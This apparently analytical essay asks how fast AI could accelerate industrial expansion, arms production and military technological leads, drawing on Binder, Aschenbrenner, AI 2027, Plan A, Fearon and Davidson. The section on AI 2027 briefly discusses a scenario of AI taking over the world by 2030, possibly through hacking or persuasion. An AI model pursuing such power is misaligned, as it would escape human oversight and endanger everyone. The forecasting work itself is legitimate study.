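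Electricity is in a similar position in Binder's model of the American economy. It is already a large industry, and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after full automation. Electricity would take about four years to double and two more to double again, while machinery and metals would double within months. If every plant ran day and night and new equipment worked immediately, electricity could double in 2.4 years, but with realistic construction delays it would take about four.

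Binder also found that converting existing buildings and equipment would save only a few months, even under generous assumptions. Most are either in use or the wrong kind, such as housing. This is consistent with Todd, since car plants might give one new industry a quick start but are far too few to transform an economy.

In the model's basic version, living standards stay flat while nearly all the growth goes into new capacity. Investment would pass 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. Binder doubts that a real country would invest this much for so long. If investment were only 30% of output and new capacity took a year to come into use, electricity would still double within seven years.

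All these times start from full automation. A country could begin the shift earlier, with people under AI direction building the plants that make machine tools and power equipment. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the boom. But his model has no limit on labour, so it can't show how far a country would get before running out of builders and electricians.

### Can the tables support the conclusion?

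The tables describe American production in 2017. Binder argues that this makes his first estimate of the doubling time too long, because production methods in 2017 economised on expensive human labour. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets each industry use methods better suited to cheap robots, including some from 1947 that needed less machinery for the same output. Doubling times fall to between four and eight months. This result is less reliable than the first, because some of the figures for how cheaply engineers could build equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

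A more serious problem is that the tables use dollars instead of physical quantities. This works well if a dollar of machinery always buys roughly the same mix of machines. But a robot-building economy would need particular machines in enormous numbers, and a category as broad as machinery can hide a shortage of one part, such as reducers. So Denain and Rivière's parts lists are a better guide to the first few years, even though Binder's method is better at showing whether growth could continue.

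The method has one impressive success. In 1945 its inventor, the economist Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel America would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy of 1950 was fairly similar to that of 1945, whereas Binder uses the tables to describe an economy in which machinery's share is 16 times as large as it is today.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. The country would have to make everything it now imports, including the most advanced chips, or persuade its foreign suppliers to expand at the same pace.

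Energy is another uncertainty. Binder calculates that oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. With plants staffed day and night, switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 0.9 to 1.5 years, while switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 1.4. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that the solar case includes only four hours of battery storage, which is far too little for a reliable supply. Adding more batteries would slow growth. The same reader pointed out that factories can turn coal or natural gas into oil, which would ease the shortage.

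All of this assumes that AI and robots can do every job. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing Forethought's interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) writes that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and Binder largely accepts it. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be correct.

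### Which delays could better planning shorten?

Delays matter more the faster an economy grows. Suppose equipment produces new equipment at a rate *a* per year, and each new piece takes τ years to come into use. The growth rate *g* then satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

The table gives the doubling time for an economy with *a* = 1 and for one whose equipment is twice as productive.

| Delay | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 |
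|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 1 year | 15 months | 10 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 14 months |

Doubling productivity halves the doubling time if there is no construction delay. With a two-year delay, it shortens the doubling time by less than a third, and cutting the delay to one year would help almost as much. A country with slow construction might therefore gain nearly as much from AI that speeds up construction as from AI that runs factories better. The delay in the formula is shorter than the full construction time because builders install some of the materials only near the end.

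Binder estimated how far AI could shorten the delays in each industry. He assumed that permits and administration take no time, and that robot crews work around the clock and match the fastest times anyone has achieved for physical work. The next table combines some of his figures with a judgement about how far planning alone could shorten the delays.

| Delay | What planning could shorten | What would remain |
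|---|---|---|
| Permits | Preparing documents, answering objections | The decision itself |
| Construction | Idle crews, late deliveries, rework | About 6 months for a large plant |
| Precast concrete | Ordering too late | Up to 2 weeks of curing |
| Advanced chips | Time spent finding faults | Most of a roughly 90-day process |
| Large aircraft | Waiting for parts | Many months of assembly |

Removing permits entirely is a political decision that planning cannot guarantee. The model also leaves out queues. Binder gives the example of power transformers, which take about three months to make but may take years to arrive. He counts only the three months, because the rest is time spent waiting behind other orders. That is reasonable once an economy has enough transformer plants, but in the first few years of an expansion, many projects would need transformers at once. AI could decide which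 projects should get them first and design others to need fewer, but the queue would shrink only when new transformer plants opened. Those plants would themselves need machine tools, trained workers and a power connection.

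## How far could weapons development and arms production speed up?

A country preparing for war can give its weapons plants priority for machine tools, workers and power, as the United States did in the 1940s. That mainly raises the quantity of weapons rather than their quality. Many forecasts about AI and war also assume that the country with the best AI will soon have weapons decades ahead of its rivals'.

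### A lead of decades

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than the best human scientists, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He writes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that pace, an army that started with horses and trenches would have tanks after a couple of years, and supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

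Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of how much military advantage a technological lead can give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology, including guided weapons, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft. He thinks being one to three years ahead in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

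The war is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The coalition bombed for more than five weeks before the ground attack. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology produced such a lopsided result only in combination with a large gap in skill, because Iraqi units made mistakes that well-trained crews could exploit. The coalition's weapons were also already in service, with people who knew how to use them. AI would first produce a lead in designs, which is much less useful until somebody has built the weapons and trained the crews.

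The size of that lead depends on how much AI speeds up R&D. Suppose two countries start level, and one gets AI that makes its military research *k* times as fast while the other continues at the old pace. After *L* years, the leader has made *kL* years of progress and its rival has made *L*, so the leader is (*k* − 1) × *L* years ahead.

| R&D speed-up | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 3 years |
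|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.4 years | 0.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years |

Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of progress in less than a decade requires a speed-up of more than tenfold. At that pace, a head start of two or three years produces roughly the technological gap seen in the Gulf War. With a threefold speed-up, close to the limit for a project that spends 30% of its time on physical work, the same head start produces a gap of four to six years. That is much smaller than the Gulf War's gap, though it could still matter a great deal in an even fight.

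Aschenbrenner also expects enormous quantities of weapons, including millions of interceptors and billions of drones, but he expects rapidly multiplying robot factories to build them after machines have taken over physical labour. Before then, a country would have faster research and whatever extra output AI-directed workers could manage. He concedes that unknown frictions could slow progress, though he thinks a billion superintelligent scientists would achieve a lot anyway.

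### Would twice the economy mean 30 years of technology?

In their January 2026 podcast, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss a related claim, that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The 30-year figure probably comes from past economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. A country with twice its rival's output would therefore have the output its rival could expect in 30 years, and it might also have the technology of that time.

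This fails as a general rule because total output depends on population as well as technology. The same paper uses the example of an American economy eight times the size of Britain's. That is three doublings, or 90 years of growth, but American weapons are not 90 years ahead of British ones.

Output per person would be a better guide in normal times, but a poor one in the years before full automation, because it could rise without any new weapons designs. If AI direction doubled output in those years, for example, the country would produce twice as many of today's missiles.

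The argument is more plausible when it is based on research budgets, because a country with twice the output can pay for twice as many researchers. If doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast (λ = 0.5 in the research formula), the larger country gains about 0.4 years on its rival each year and needs more than 70 years to build a 30-year lead. If AI also made research ten times as fast in both countries, the larger one would have a 30-year lead after about seven years. Economic size could therefore matter much more once AI had accelerated research, but the lead would still take years to build.

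Copying would shorten any of these leads. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could leave the others behind, because the leader has to discover each technology while the others can imitate it. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and a rival who obtains a robot or a chip can take it apart. Weapons are especially exposed to copying because firing them leaves wreckage for the enemy to study. A rival still needs factories to build what it copies, so it would catch up in knowledge faster than in production.

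### Twelve years to a first version

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in June 2025 that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years from their official start to deliver an initial capability. The next table divides those 12 years into stages, and both the division and the time savings are assumptions. The third column assumes that thinking takes no time and everything else takes as long as it does today.

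| Stage | Today | Instant thinking | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 years | 0.5 years | Measurements, and deciding what to buy |
| Prototype | 2 years | 1.5 years | Making and fitting parts |
| Tests and redesign | 3 years | 2 years | Flights, firings and sea trials |
| Approval | 1 year | 0.5 years | Decisions by officials and legislators |
| First production | 2 years | 1.5 years | Tools, materials and assembly |
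| Training and fielding | 1 year | 1 year | Practice with the new equipment |
| Total | 12 years | 7 years | |

On these assumptions, the programme runs 1.7 times as fast. If better designs also halved the two years of testing, it would run twice as fast. To save much more time, the government would have to change how it buys weapons, for instance by building the factory while tests continue.

Overlapping design and production is risky. The shipyard building the US Navy's Constellation-class frigates began work in 2022, before the design was finished. GAO found in 2024 that the first ship would be about three years late, and in November 2025 the Navy cancelled the ships that the yard had not yet started. An AI that could complete a ship's detailed design in weeks would make such failures less likely, provided the Navy also stopped changing its requirements.

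Sometimes weapons that have already been built can't be used because their software is unfinished. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused for about a year to accept new F-35 fighters with an upgraded computer system, largely because the software wasn't ready. Completed aircraft were parked in the meantime. Faster programming and testing would have put more aircraft into service without any extra factory workers.

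Organisations cause delays too, as the political scientist James Fearon discusses in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He imagines an AI with a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work. Somebody has to turn the idea into factories, production processes and what he calls "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and the armed forces then face thousands more before they can use the result. The people who make these decisions want different things and often withhold information, and even a brilliant plan wouldn't settle an argument between two services about who should pay.

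Fearon's point applies most strongly in peacetime, since governments can overrule such disputes when they fear losing a war. The Forethought podcast suggests that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth. But a leader can also rush a bad design into production when no one is able to object.

### Code and cheap drones

Software weapons avoid most of the stages in the table because they need no factory and an update can reach equipment already in service. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if the first superintelligent systems could hack well enough to shut down an enemy's forces.

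Fearon agrees that AI would probably speed up attacks on military computer systems, but he expects damage to an enemy's nuclear communications to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical force before the defender recovered. Defenders can also isolate their most important systems from outside networks, and they could use their own AI to find flaws first. Even so, a small lead in AI could have military effects soonest in software, because nothing physical has to be built.

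Small drones are the fastest-changing physical weapons, and Ukraine's drone industry is the best example of rapid design combined with human assembly. In 2024, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the state bought about 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through a camera. It planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Many small firms assemble the drones largely by hand. Makers often change designs within weeks or a few months, because each side keeps finding new ways to block the other's drones and soldiers tell them what has stopped working.

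Drone development is quick mainly because a test flight risks only a few hundred dollars of equipment and nobody's life, and the army will accept a drone that works most of the time. An air force can't develop a crewed fighter this way. Ukraine achieved these short cycles with human designers, so they don't measure what AI can add. Suppose a change takes eight weeks, with three spent on analysis and programming and five on getting parts, building the new version and teaching pilots to fly it. If AI did the analysis and programming instantly, the cycle would take five weeks, making it 1.6 times as fast.

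The industry has also relied heavily on motors, batteries, magnets and electronics from China. Ukrainian workshops could expand quickly because Chinese factories already made these parts in huge numbers, mostly for civilian products. A country at war with its main supplier would have to build parts factories before it could repeat Ukraine's growth. This is why Ukrainian firms have been trying to make more of the parts themselves.

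So far, better drones have brought real but limited advantages. In Fearon's examples, they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances. But Russia has expanded its own drone production, so Ukraine has had to keep changing its designs to preserve any lead.

### Shells and missiles

Ammunition production has grown much more slowly than drone production. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States made about 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, but production that year was around 40,000 a month. Output had nearly tripled in more than three years, even though shells are a fairly simple product with an old design and strong political support.

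Explosives were one of the obstacles. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and came to depend on imports. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky, which it expected to be ready in 2028. An explosives plant is like the refinery in the earlier example, and a drone workshop is like the pump plant. AI-directed labour could therefore help a country make far more drones while its supply of explosives barely grew.

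Missiles have this problem too, and their supply chains are longer. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with the Pentagon to raise annual production to 2,000 over seven years. Production would then grow about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years.

Suppose a plant has enough workers to assemble 2,000 missiles a year, but its suppliers can deliver only 800 rocket motors and 1,000 guidance units. It makes 800 missiles. If AI helps the assemblers work twice as fast, the plant still makes 800. If AI helps the motor factory cut its reject rate from 10% to 2%, the plant makes about 870. Adding a shift at the motor factory might then raise output to 1,000, where the guidance units become the limit. AI might be good at finding these bottlenecks across thousands of suppliers, but removing one often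 means building something.

Raw materials can also run short for political reasons. Arms makers use gallium, germanium and antimony. China banned exports of all three to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban in November 2025 for about a year. AI could look for substitutes and redesign components around them, though the new components would need testing. Opening new mines and refineries would take longer.

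Arms production grows slowly in peacetime partly because companies hesitate to build factories for orders that may stop when a war ends, and governments hesitate to pay for capacity they may never use. The seven-year Patriot plan shows what a company will do with long-term orders, but a country fighting for survival might expand production considerably faster. The Kentucky plant is a better guide to the delay that money alone can't remove, although it too went through ordinary peacetime procedures.

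### What AI has saved so far

In December 2025 the US Navy announced Ship OS, a $448 million programme to bring software from the data company Palantir to shipbuilders and their suppliers. The Navy said pilot projects had cut the time to plan submarine schedules at the shipbuilder Electric Boat from 160 hours to under 10 minutes, and the time to review materials at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard from weeks to less than an hour.

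The first of these is almost a thousandfold speed-up of one planning task. But 160 hours is four weeks of work for one person, and a submarine takes years to build. The figures also come from a customer explaining why it is spending $448 million, and they don't include any change in the number of submarines built. American yards had recently been delivering about 1.2 attack submarines a year, while the Navy's goal was two.

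Better schedules could still be worth far more than the planning time saved if they kept welders working when a delivery was late. The Navy could test this by comparing how long welders sit idle and how fast hull sections are finished at yards with and without the software. Better results at the yards with the software would be much stronger evidence of faster arms production than the time saved on planning.

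### Does a conventional lead matter against nuclear weapons?

Even a country with decades of technological advantage might not be able to use it against a nuclear power. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between economic size and security, because a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to deter a determined great power, but its own weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

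Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. On this view, neither a tenfold rise in arms output nor a 30-year technological lead would make it safe to march on a nuclear power's capital.

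Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

Fearon replies that a disarming attack would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, with no chance to test the whole plan. If an attacker has to destroy 200 separate weapons and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 99.9% each, the chance is 82%. These figures assume that the failures are independent, but a shared fault, such as a wrong assumption about how the defender hides its launchers, could leave many weapons intact at once. The defender can also add decoys and move its weapons.

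Missile defence on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would have to wait for full automation. A thousand interceptors for each of 100 enemy missiles comes to 100,000, which would take about 160 years to build at the 2025 rate of Patriot production. Even if AI-directed labour raised output tenfold, which is the optimistic estimate, building them would take about 16 years. Patriots also can't stop intercontinental missiles, and the interceptors designed to do so are much scarcer.

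Aschenbrenner also answers that superintelligence might invent something new, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon objects that if we allow AI any capability that physics permits, we can no longer discuss policy sensibly, because we can always imagine another threat. That is a fair objection to the method, but it doesn't rule out such an invention. The disagreement is narrower for the years before full automation, because any invention that needed new hardware would still have to be prototyped, tested and produced.

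The time it takes to respond may be the weakest part of the case for deterrence. Fearon expects a threatened state to restore its ability to retaliate, but admits that this could be costly and dangerous. If AI improved the analysis of existing sensor data within months, while replacement submarines took a decade, the state might be vulnerable in between. Adding decoys and changing patrols would help much sooner, but the state's leaders might not know whether they had done enough.

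Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warn that a state could attack first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its weapons, even if that belief was false. Exaggerated claims about how fast AI can produce new weapons could therefore make such an attack more likely.

Conventional weapons could still matter a lot under Fearon's argument. He accepts that the first countries to exploit AI on the battlefield might take territory from states without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Better targeting could help there if the defender had no time to adapt. In that kind of war, a lead of two or three years in software, drones and targeting might be enough, even if new ships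 and aircraft were still a decade away.

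## Which forecasts of technological and military change depend on this stage?

Forecasters who predict sweeping technological or military change have to assume something about the period when AI can do most of the thinking but people still do most of the physical work. Some expect this period to pass quickly, some expect it to last for decades, and others avoid the question by starting their models when machines can already do every job.

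### AI 2027: five times wartime speed

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine an American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and soon builds superintelligence. They call much of the scenario guesswork. In one of its two endings, AI takes over the world by 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the industrial part in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He expects the outside world to have changed little when superintelligence arrives, because AI companies will automate their own research before other people's jobs. After that, they will need factories. He imagines a company buying car plants, or partnering with their owners, and converting the plants to make humanoids, mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles and machine tools. At first the company would also pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, where AI would coach unskilled workers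 through their phones, much as Shulman described.

In the scenario, this transformation takes about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues started with the pace of the American economy in the Second World War and guessed that superintelligent managers could go about five times faster. As in his reply to Todd, Kokotajlo reasons from how far the best performers outpace the rest. He argues that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. He admits that there is no data on this.

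Wartime America raised the weight of its aircraft output 64-fold in five years. If robot production grew five times as fast, as the guess implies, it would rise 64-fold in one year. Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, a rate of 44,000 a year. A 64-fold rise would bring that to 2.8 million a year. Denain and Rivière think human managers could reach that level about three years after demand jumps. An output of 2.8 million is still far below the billion a year that Kokotajlo suggested to Todd.

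Under Amdahl's law, the factor of five is also possible only if less than a fifth of the wartime build-up was time that no manager could save. If 30% of the build-up was fixed, five years of wartime expansion would still take at least 18 months, and if half was fixed, it would take at least two and a half years.

Kokotajlo answers that the wartime record already includes shortages, regulations and other bottlenecks, which people overcame with time and effort. He argues that superintelligence should overcome them faster, unless someone can name a specific obstacle that it can't. He looked into several minerals that critics had suggested and found none scarce enough to change his forecast. That is a reasonable answer about minerals, but many small delays could add up to as much lost time as one serious shortage.

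If the assumption about factories is too optimistic, OpenBrain could still build superintelligence, because that work happens in data centres. But the AI would depend on human workers and suppliers for longer, which would give governments more time to respond. A takeover by 2030 would be less plausible unless the AI could gain power through hacking or persuasion before it had many robots.

### Plan A: fast growth during a slowdown

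In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent AI from rapidly improving itself, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the mid-2030s they pause AI progress at the level of top human experts in almost every profession. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project gives something like this plan a 5 to 20% chance.

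Even with the slowdown, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo attributes this to an artificial workforce of AI systems and robots that grows as fast as industry can make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. The effect is small at first because the artificial workforce is small.

Suppose there are 100 human workers and one artificial worker, the artificial workforce doubles every year, and output is proportional to the total number of workers.

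| Year | Artificial workers | Total workers | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 108 | 4% |
| 6 | 64 | 164 | 24% |
| 8 | 256 | 356 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 84% |

This works only if artificial workers can replace people in every job. If they could do only desk work, output would soon approach the ceiling set by physical labour. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, that ceiling was twice the original output, and output growing 85% a year would reach it in little more than a year. Plan A therefore needs large numbers of capable robots by the early 2030s.

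It also needs heavy investment. Growth of 85% a year means doubling about every 13 or 14 months. Binder's main estimates come close to this only if the economy reinvests everything, though better production methods could leave room for some consumption. Doubling every six months would be harder. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the whole economy grows that fast only if every plant runs around the clock with no stops for maintenance.

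Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, describes a yearly payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The payment grows 64-fold in those two years, while an economy growing 85% a year would grow 3.4-fold. The scenario ties the payment to computing power, so the larger figure is probably a poor guide to how many houses or cars people could buy.

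A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year on average. If output doubled yearly once the boom began, a two-year delay would reduce the decade's growth to about 50-fold. If every doubling took twice as long, growth would be 14-fold. Either would be extraordinary, so AI could transform the economy even if the plan's exact timetable were wrong.

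A commenter with long experience of industrial sites doubted the timetable more fundamentally. The commenter agreed that AI would eventually run robots well, but wrote that even basic factory tasks often need specialists, and that some, such as folding sheet metal, are extremely difficult for machine learning. The commenter also thought that factories that build themselves would take years even in an extremely aggressive case, because of permits, raw materials and transport. The commenter expected a major robotics company founded today to need until about 2040 to mature, and noted that SpaceX was founded before Facebook but was only now going public.

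The date of a stock market listing is a poor measure of how fast factories can expand. AI as good as top experts would also have much of the specialist knowledge the commenter has in mind. The point about sheet metal is stronger, because knowing how metal should fold doesn't give a robot the touch and control to fold it. The project's reply to similar doubts was that robotics advances along with AI research, so AI companies close to automating their research are probably also close to having robots that can run mines and power plants. Binder makes much the same argument, but it doesn't show how soon anyone could build enough durable machines for the AI to operate.

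Part of Plan A would be less necessary if factory output grew more slowly. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which American output grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output increases ninefold in ten years. Under Plan A, governments prevent this by confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all sides can monitor and limiting it to about one doubling a year. If the growth rates were 25% and 20% instead, the ratio would increase only about 1.5-fold in ten years. The two countries would then have less reason to limit each other's factories, though they might still want to limit AI itself.

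### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much longer interval. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting companies and the public to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if methods improve quickly.

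Their best historical example for industry is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around electric power, with new layouts and ways of organising the work, and this took decades.

AI might shorten that process in a way electricity could not, by designing the new layout, training the workers and helping managers through the change. If so, the historical record would be a poor guide. But in the software study by Demirer and colleagues, a very large increase in code led to only a modest rise in releases. Factories, which also have machines to move, could easily do worse until AI gets better at testing, coordination and judgement.

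*A.I. and Our Economic Future* describes a compromise between these positions. Automating intelligence could well speed up American growth, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years, but "weak links" would slow the acceleration. For example, people now have access to 100 million times as many transistors as computer users had in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times as productive.

Most economists expect even less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked them about a world in 2030 where AI performs as well as highly competent chief executives and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. On average, they gave this a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected annual growth of about 3.5%, compared with 85% in Plan A. The two forecasts assume AI and robots with fairly similar abilities, so most of the gap must come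 from how quickly companies build and use the machines. The economists may have assumed ordinary adoption without considering how AI could accelerate it.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed a much stronger form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagree about how likely that is. The statement is consistent with either side's forecast for the years when AI can think well but can't yet do most physical work.

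### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson starts his argument about national power after this interval. In Forethought's paper on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, he assumes that machines have automated both cognitive and physical labour. An economy can then turn its output into more workers, so a bigger economy grows faster. He uses the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - cY_0t}$$

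Here *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time and *c* sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose *c* is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

The larger economy's output would become infinite in year 50, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. Until they did, its lead would keep widening even though both countries had the same technology.

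AI-directed human labour brings a gain that each country can make only once. If one economy were twice the size of another and both raised output fivefold, the larger would still be twice the size of the smaller. Before full automation, AI could therefore change who starts ahead, but it could not produce the ever-widening lead that Davidson describes.

A country's starting share of world output matters because other countries can trade with each other. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow everyone else if the other three quarters formed a trading bloc, so Davidson thinks the leader needs more than half. He finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's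 would go from 25:75 to 200:75, giving the United States about 73% of the total. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

But no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, while a gradual separation would reduce it less. A leading country that expected its economy to double every year might accept such a loss, but one still relying on human workers would lose much more because it would take longer to recover.

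Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If it owned $1 trillion of factories and equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. With yearly doubling, it would have only $1.7 trillion over the same period. He originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely immediately after AGI, but now finds it more plausible because AI might already be far beyond AGI by the time the company started expanding.

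### Better AI or more factories?

China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States and can build a new plant in less than half the time. If AI makes intellectual work abundant everywhere, the country with more factories might gain more from it than the country with the best AI.

The two-input formula shows when this would happen. Suppose the AI leader has 100 units of cognitive input and 1 of physical input, while the manufacturing leader has 10 of cognitive input and 2 of physical input.

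| Elasticity | Output of the AI leader | Output of the manufacturing leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 5.2 |

If thinking is a poor substitute for machines and manual labor, the manufacturing leader wins, even though its AI supplies only a tenth as much cognitive input as the AI leader's. It also has a head start in building robots. But if good planning and design can largely make up for scarce equipment, the AI leader wins easily. The manufacturing leader also needs reasonably good AI to win, because its many factories help little if it can't direct them better than before.

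The main reply is that an AI leader doesn't need its own factories. Forethought describes American AI telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with their existing machines. American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell this service, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. A single AI company might keep most of the profit, but competition between several might leave much of it to the German manufacturers.

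An AI leader could therefore become rich without building much at home, but its military power would depend more on where the robots are. The German government, for example, could tax robots in Germany or stop exports. Those robots would also build the next ones there, so production might stay spread across the world. Davidson expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if America has a big lead in AI.

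This arrangement works best between allies. American companies might direct factories in Germany or Japan, but they would be very unlikely to run China's missile plants. If the US government banned such sales abroad to protect its lead, American AI companies would lose a lot of revenue and Chinese competitors might take their place. Before full automation, the United States would therefore depend heavily on keeping its allies, while China could rely more on its own factories.

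### When does an early lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two competing economies to find out whether an early lead in AGI grows or fades. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely each uses AI, and computing hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Copying and slow investment work against the leader.

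A much simpler version shows why the outcome can change abruptly. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead, and each year its advantages widen the gap by 40% while copying closes 30% of it. The gap then grows by a tenth each year and reaches 26% after ten years. If slow factory construction halves the effect of the leader's advantages to 20%, the gap shrinks by a tenth each year and falls to about 3.5% after ten years.

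Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, and a lead became permanent in some but not others. Income and experience could be enough to make a lead permanent even if AI never rapidly improved itself. He also found that the follower gains most by acting while the gap is small. Leads from investment and wide use are easier to counter than leads from AI improving itself.

The simulations show which conditions make a lead last, but not how likely those conditions are. They also assume that AGI can fully replace human labour, which leaves out the period when people still do the physical work. During that period, an AI leader would have to hire workers and wait for factories before it could earn and reinvest the full gain. That should weaken the effect of investment and give the follower more time, unless the leader already has plenty of factories. The model keeps the strength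 of each effect constant, so it can't show a lead that fades at first and then grows once robots do the physical work.

### How many years ahead?

The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not a published forecast. They start from the earlier rule for military research that a leader whose R&D runs *k* times as fast for *T* years gains (*k* − 1)*T* years on a rival that stays at the old pace.

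A rival will probably make progress too, though. It might copy each of the leader's advances after a delay, or develop equally good AI a little later. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* places China's leading AI company about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. The next table shows the gap after two years in each case.

| What the rival does | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
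| Continues at the old pace | 2 years | 4 years | 18 years |
| Copies every advance after one year | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Copies every advance, with AI making copying *k* times faster | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Gets equally good AI after six months | 0.5 years | 1 year | 4.5 years |

In an online discussion, Kokotajlo argued that engineers without AI would still need months or years to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and that the leader would have moved on by then. This matches the second row, where a rival that copies everything within a year is still ten years behind a leader at *k* = 10. Davidson replied that if the rival also had good AI, copying should speed up as much as invention. In the third row, that reduces the gap to one year. Davidson accepted that the rival might fail to keep up if its AI was six months behind while progress was extremely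 rapid.

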